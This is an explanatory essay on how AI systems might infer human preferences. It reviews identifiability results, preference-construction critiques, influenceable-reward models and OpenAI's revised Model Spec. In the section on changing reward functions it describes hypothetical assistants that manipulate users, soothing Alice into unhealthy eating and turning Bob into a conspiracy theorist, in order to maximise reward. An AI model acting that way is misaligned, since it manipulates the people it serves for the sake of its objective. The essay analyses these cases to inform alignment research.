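When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest. We might expect this rule to eliminate the anti-rational reading, which looks contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann test whether it does, measuring the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them.

Suppose we have a program that describes the correct pair. Adding a short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", produces the person's policy, and a few more instructions turn that policy into any of the three readings above. For the rational reading, we give a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, and add a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. So the program for each reading can be only slightly longer than the program for the correct pair. The same argument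 shows that it can be only slightly longer than the shortest program for any pair that produces the policy.

A similar argument applies to a realistic account of someone's preferences and biases. If we reverse the sign of every reward and also have the planner treat each reward as its opposite, the two changes cancel and the person's behaviour stays the same. These changes make the program barely longer, so we can't tell what a person wants from the exact opposite by choosing the simpler account.

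The length of a program depends on the programming language. We could design a language that expresses the correct pair in a single character, but only if we already knew the pair. It therefore seems fair that Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their result to languages that express the basic operations, such as reversing a sign, in short programs.

They also make a stronger conjecture, that a reasonable account of a person is considerably more complex than the three crude ones, so a learner that favours simplicity will choose a wrong account over a reasonable one. Their main argument is that a reasonable account has to contain a great deal of detail about biases, such as why an arbitrary number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. It also has to settle disputed questions, such as which choices between the Allais gambles are rational. The conjecture is plausible, but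 the main negative result doesn't need it, because a learner can't use simplicity to choose between the reasonable account and the sign-reversed one if they are about equally simple.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as roughly rational behaviour or which rewards are likely, and that it can't get these from observation. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few of them, combined with enough data, would let a learner infer the rest.

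### What researchers have assumed instead

Some researchers build particular biases into the planner. In 2015 work, Owain Evans and co-authors estimated a person's preferences together with short-sighted planning and a bias towards immediate rewards. Such a model could allow for the possibility that the man watching videos would rather sleep. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that a list of biases is limited by current knowledge of psychology, and a bias missing from the list may distort the inferred preferences.

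In 2019, Rohin Shah and co-authors suggested learning the biases from data as well. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss methods of this kind, in which the planner starts close to noisily rational and then adapts to a person's systematic errors. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that the theorem still applies, because the learner needs some limit on the errors it will consider. Starting near rationality is such a limit, and in practice it excludes the anti-rational reading. But the learner still cannot determine whether the diner's true preference for cake is 0.90 or −0.41, since a person near either value could be trying to get what she wants.

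Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour models of resource rationality, in which people make good use of limited time, attention and computing power. Such a model could explain many biases at once and would restrict which errors a learner considers. Armstrong and Mindermann doubted one version of this idea, which treats biases as optimal in the environments where humans evolved. They thought it extremely difficult to carry out, and pointed out that it assumes human goals are roughly what evolution selected for. A version based only on how long people have to think avoids the second objection, but the modeller still has to decide what people are trying to achieve with their limited resources.

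In formal structure only, the planner and reward function correspond to the rule of thumb and the underlying preferences in Salant and Rubinstein's model of framing. In both problems, the analyst observes only the choices that the two produce together. Constructing P* doesn't require estimating either one, and because the diner's choices conflict, P* leaves cake and fruit unranked. But P* still depends on an assumption about the planner, because the anti-rational reading would reverse every comparison P* makes. Bernheim's premise that people try to benefit themselves excludes that reading. P* is also hard to combine with the noisy-choice formula, because exp(b × U) is never zero. Each option on a menu therefore has some chance of being chosen, and P* ranks nothing.

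### Roles instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the problem is more fundamental than errors in choice. They call approaches that treat preferences as the basic standard of alignment "preferentist", a term from the philosophy of welfare. Developers who align a system with a single reward function for a person assume that her preferences are complete, stay the same over time, and do not depend on context or on other people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject all of these assumptions, holding that people construct preferences from their reasons and values and may never decide how to trade one value off against another.

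Part of their answer is to use models that can store an interval for each utility or rank only some pairs of options. For our diner, such a model could represent her preference for cake as the interval from −0.41 to 2.20, the range in the table above. Because the interval contains zero, it does not establish which dish she prefers.

They also propose a different target. A system with a narrow task should follow standards suited to that task, and a general assistant should follow the ideal of a good assistant. The people affected should negotiate and agree on these standards. Learning a reward function would still suit limited tasks in which people are willing to weigh their values against each other.

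This could make some decisions much easier. The users of a lunch-ordering program might agree that it should list dishes in random order and should not accept payment for listing one first, without anyone knowing whether a particular user truly prefers cake. Other decisions remain hard. If a user asks in the morning for help avoiding cake and then orders cake at noon, people may disagree about what a good assistant should do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their paper as a broad research agenda rather than a decisive case for any one proposal.

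### When the system can change what people want

An AI system that only observes people can misread what they want, but an assistant they use every day may also change it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant can follow either her earlier request or her current one. If its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it could also soothe her worries about her health until she is content to eat badly. She would end up satisfied with an outcome that would have horrified her at the start.

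To study such cases, Carroll and colleagues add a variable θ to the standard mathematical model of sequential decisions. θ stands for the person's state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The reward from an action depends on θ, and the system's actions can change θ. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single way of acting is best according to every state of mind the person could reach.

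Their main example is Bob, whom a system can expose to conspiracy theories. In his natural state he wants the system never to do this, but exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist who wants it always to. The first exposure scores −100, because the natural Bob evaluates it, and each later one scores 100, because the influenced Bob does. Constant exposure over ten steps therefore earns −100 + 9 × 100 = 800. If doing nothing scores zero, a system that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur will turn him into a conspiracy theorist.

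Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time come close to this objective, since each click reflects the user's state of mind at that moment. An obvious remedy is to judge everything by the person's initial preferences, but this can lock those preferences in. If Bob starts in his natural state, the system leaves him alone. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, it keeps showing him conspiracy theories, which prevents him from changing his mind. Similarly, a therapy chatbot trained on a client's first answers might encourage unhealthy patterns of thought that the client would otherwise have come to question.

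"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight objectives. Each one either leads to influence that seems undesirable or is so cautious that, in many situations, the only acceptable action is to do nothing. An example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows a drawback of caution. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he doesn't expect it to make him happy, and he never gets started. His assistant could motivate him, but he would then come to dislike the life he had wanted. Neither choice satisfies both Derek as he is now and Derek as he would become.

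Suppose instead that the system introduces Bob to a difficult kind of music, which he dislikes at first and later loves. Many people would now approve of the influence, even though the mathematics is the same. Carroll and colleagues therefore point out that the formal structure alone may not identify the right objective. Their examples are small and deliberately simple, and matching each objective to a real training method requires further simplifications. Still, the examples show that a developer can't avoid the question of which objective is right by saying that the system just gives people what they want. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

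Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite findings from behavioral economics that the preferences people express depend on how a question is worded and how they have to answer it. They infer that asking about a preference is already an intervention. Choosing can be one too, since people often value an option more highly after choosing it, especially if their preference was weak to begin with. An assistant that asks a hesitant user "cake or fruit?" may therefore create the preference it records.

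Kanwal and Tran also divide preferences into layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and a person's sense of identity to lasting values. A person can want cake now while intending to lose weight and thinking of herself as someone who enjoys life. Kanwal and Tran propose that developers regulate how AI systems influence people's preferences over time, instead of treating alignment as satisfying fixed preferences. Manipulation should be limited, and changes in preferences should remain coherent, rest on good information, leave people more capable, and be changes they endorse on reflection.

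This approach accounts for influence, but it gives whoever sets the limits considerable power over what other people come to value. "Endorse on reflection" is also hard to apply to someone like Bob, because after equally careful reflection, the influenced Bob may approve of how he changed while the natural Bob may object.

### The case for stated principles

*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should align systems with explicit axioms instead of observed human behaviour, at least before release. Its main reason is that people are fairly good at stating rational principles but rather bad at following them. A system trained to imitate people's behaviour would learn their lapses as well as their aims.

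Rodemann and colleagues also make a statistical argument. People who give feedback to AI companies are not a random sample of those whom the systems will affect. Respondents tend to agree with whatever a question proposes, and to favour the first or last item in a list. Researchers may also be unable to observe important causes of behaviour. More data reduces random sampling error but none of these biases, so a very large data set can give a precise but biased estimate. Once a model has learned these biases, they are also hard to separate from the rest of what it has learned. For that reason, they prefer that developers use observed behaviour after release, to explain and correct a finished system.

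As a motivating example, they cite research by Hannah Kirk and co-authors, who found that the preferences people showed in conversations with chatbots differed from those they had stated in an earlier survey. To conclude that the conversations were the less accurate source, we need a separate reason to trust the survey. Without one, the argument is circular in the same way as some economists' definitions of a mistake.

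Axioms can remove inconsistencies. If we require that a dish's position not affect its value, the learner must infer the same preference for the diner under both displays, and the assistant will stop changing what it orders whenever the canteen moves the cake. But 0.90 and −0.41 both satisfy the axiom, so it doesn't determine which dish the assistant should order. People also disagree about some axioms, as Slovic and Tversky found with the Allais gambles. The case for an axiom is strongest when people already accept it and it has a definite implication, such as preferring the cheaper of two identical products.

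### OpenAI's Model Spec

Developers of chatbots already combine written principles with evidence about what each user wants. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that more capable models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. It wants models to serve what people value, within boundaries it sets and subject to human oversight, and to treat instructions as usually the clearest signal of what people value.

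Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the five basic values now in OpenAI's Model Spec: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to intent is the foundation. A new subsection explains how models should use conversations, memories and other context as evidence of a person's intentions and preferences. Users can ask a model to argue from a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one merely because it predicts that they would like to hear it.

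Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage most relevant to hidden preferences. In it, OpenAI warns that a model that follows instructions only literally will fail people in situations they did not foresee, but that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" would be substituting its own judgment for theirs. OpenAI gives the example of a user who might regret sending an angry email. The model can raise this and help her think it over, but it should not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made.

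The model may therefore predict what a user would prefer after more thought, but may use that prediction only to prompt her to reflect. This limits the damage from a wrong inference, since she can reject the suggestion. The model might still influence her decision through which consequences it mentions and how it describes them. The rule is easier to follow in a conversation than in a long task where the model has to make many small choices without asking.

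Mowshowitz thinks that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases. Alice's request for fast food would be a harder case, because she has given two clear instructions that conflict. As Mowshowitz reads it, OpenAI's general position is that the model should warn people about a bad decision and then let them make it. On that reading, the assistant would remind Alice of her earlier request and then order the food, so her current choice would override her earlier one. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI is asking the public where they disagree with the balance it has struck. The company also acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.
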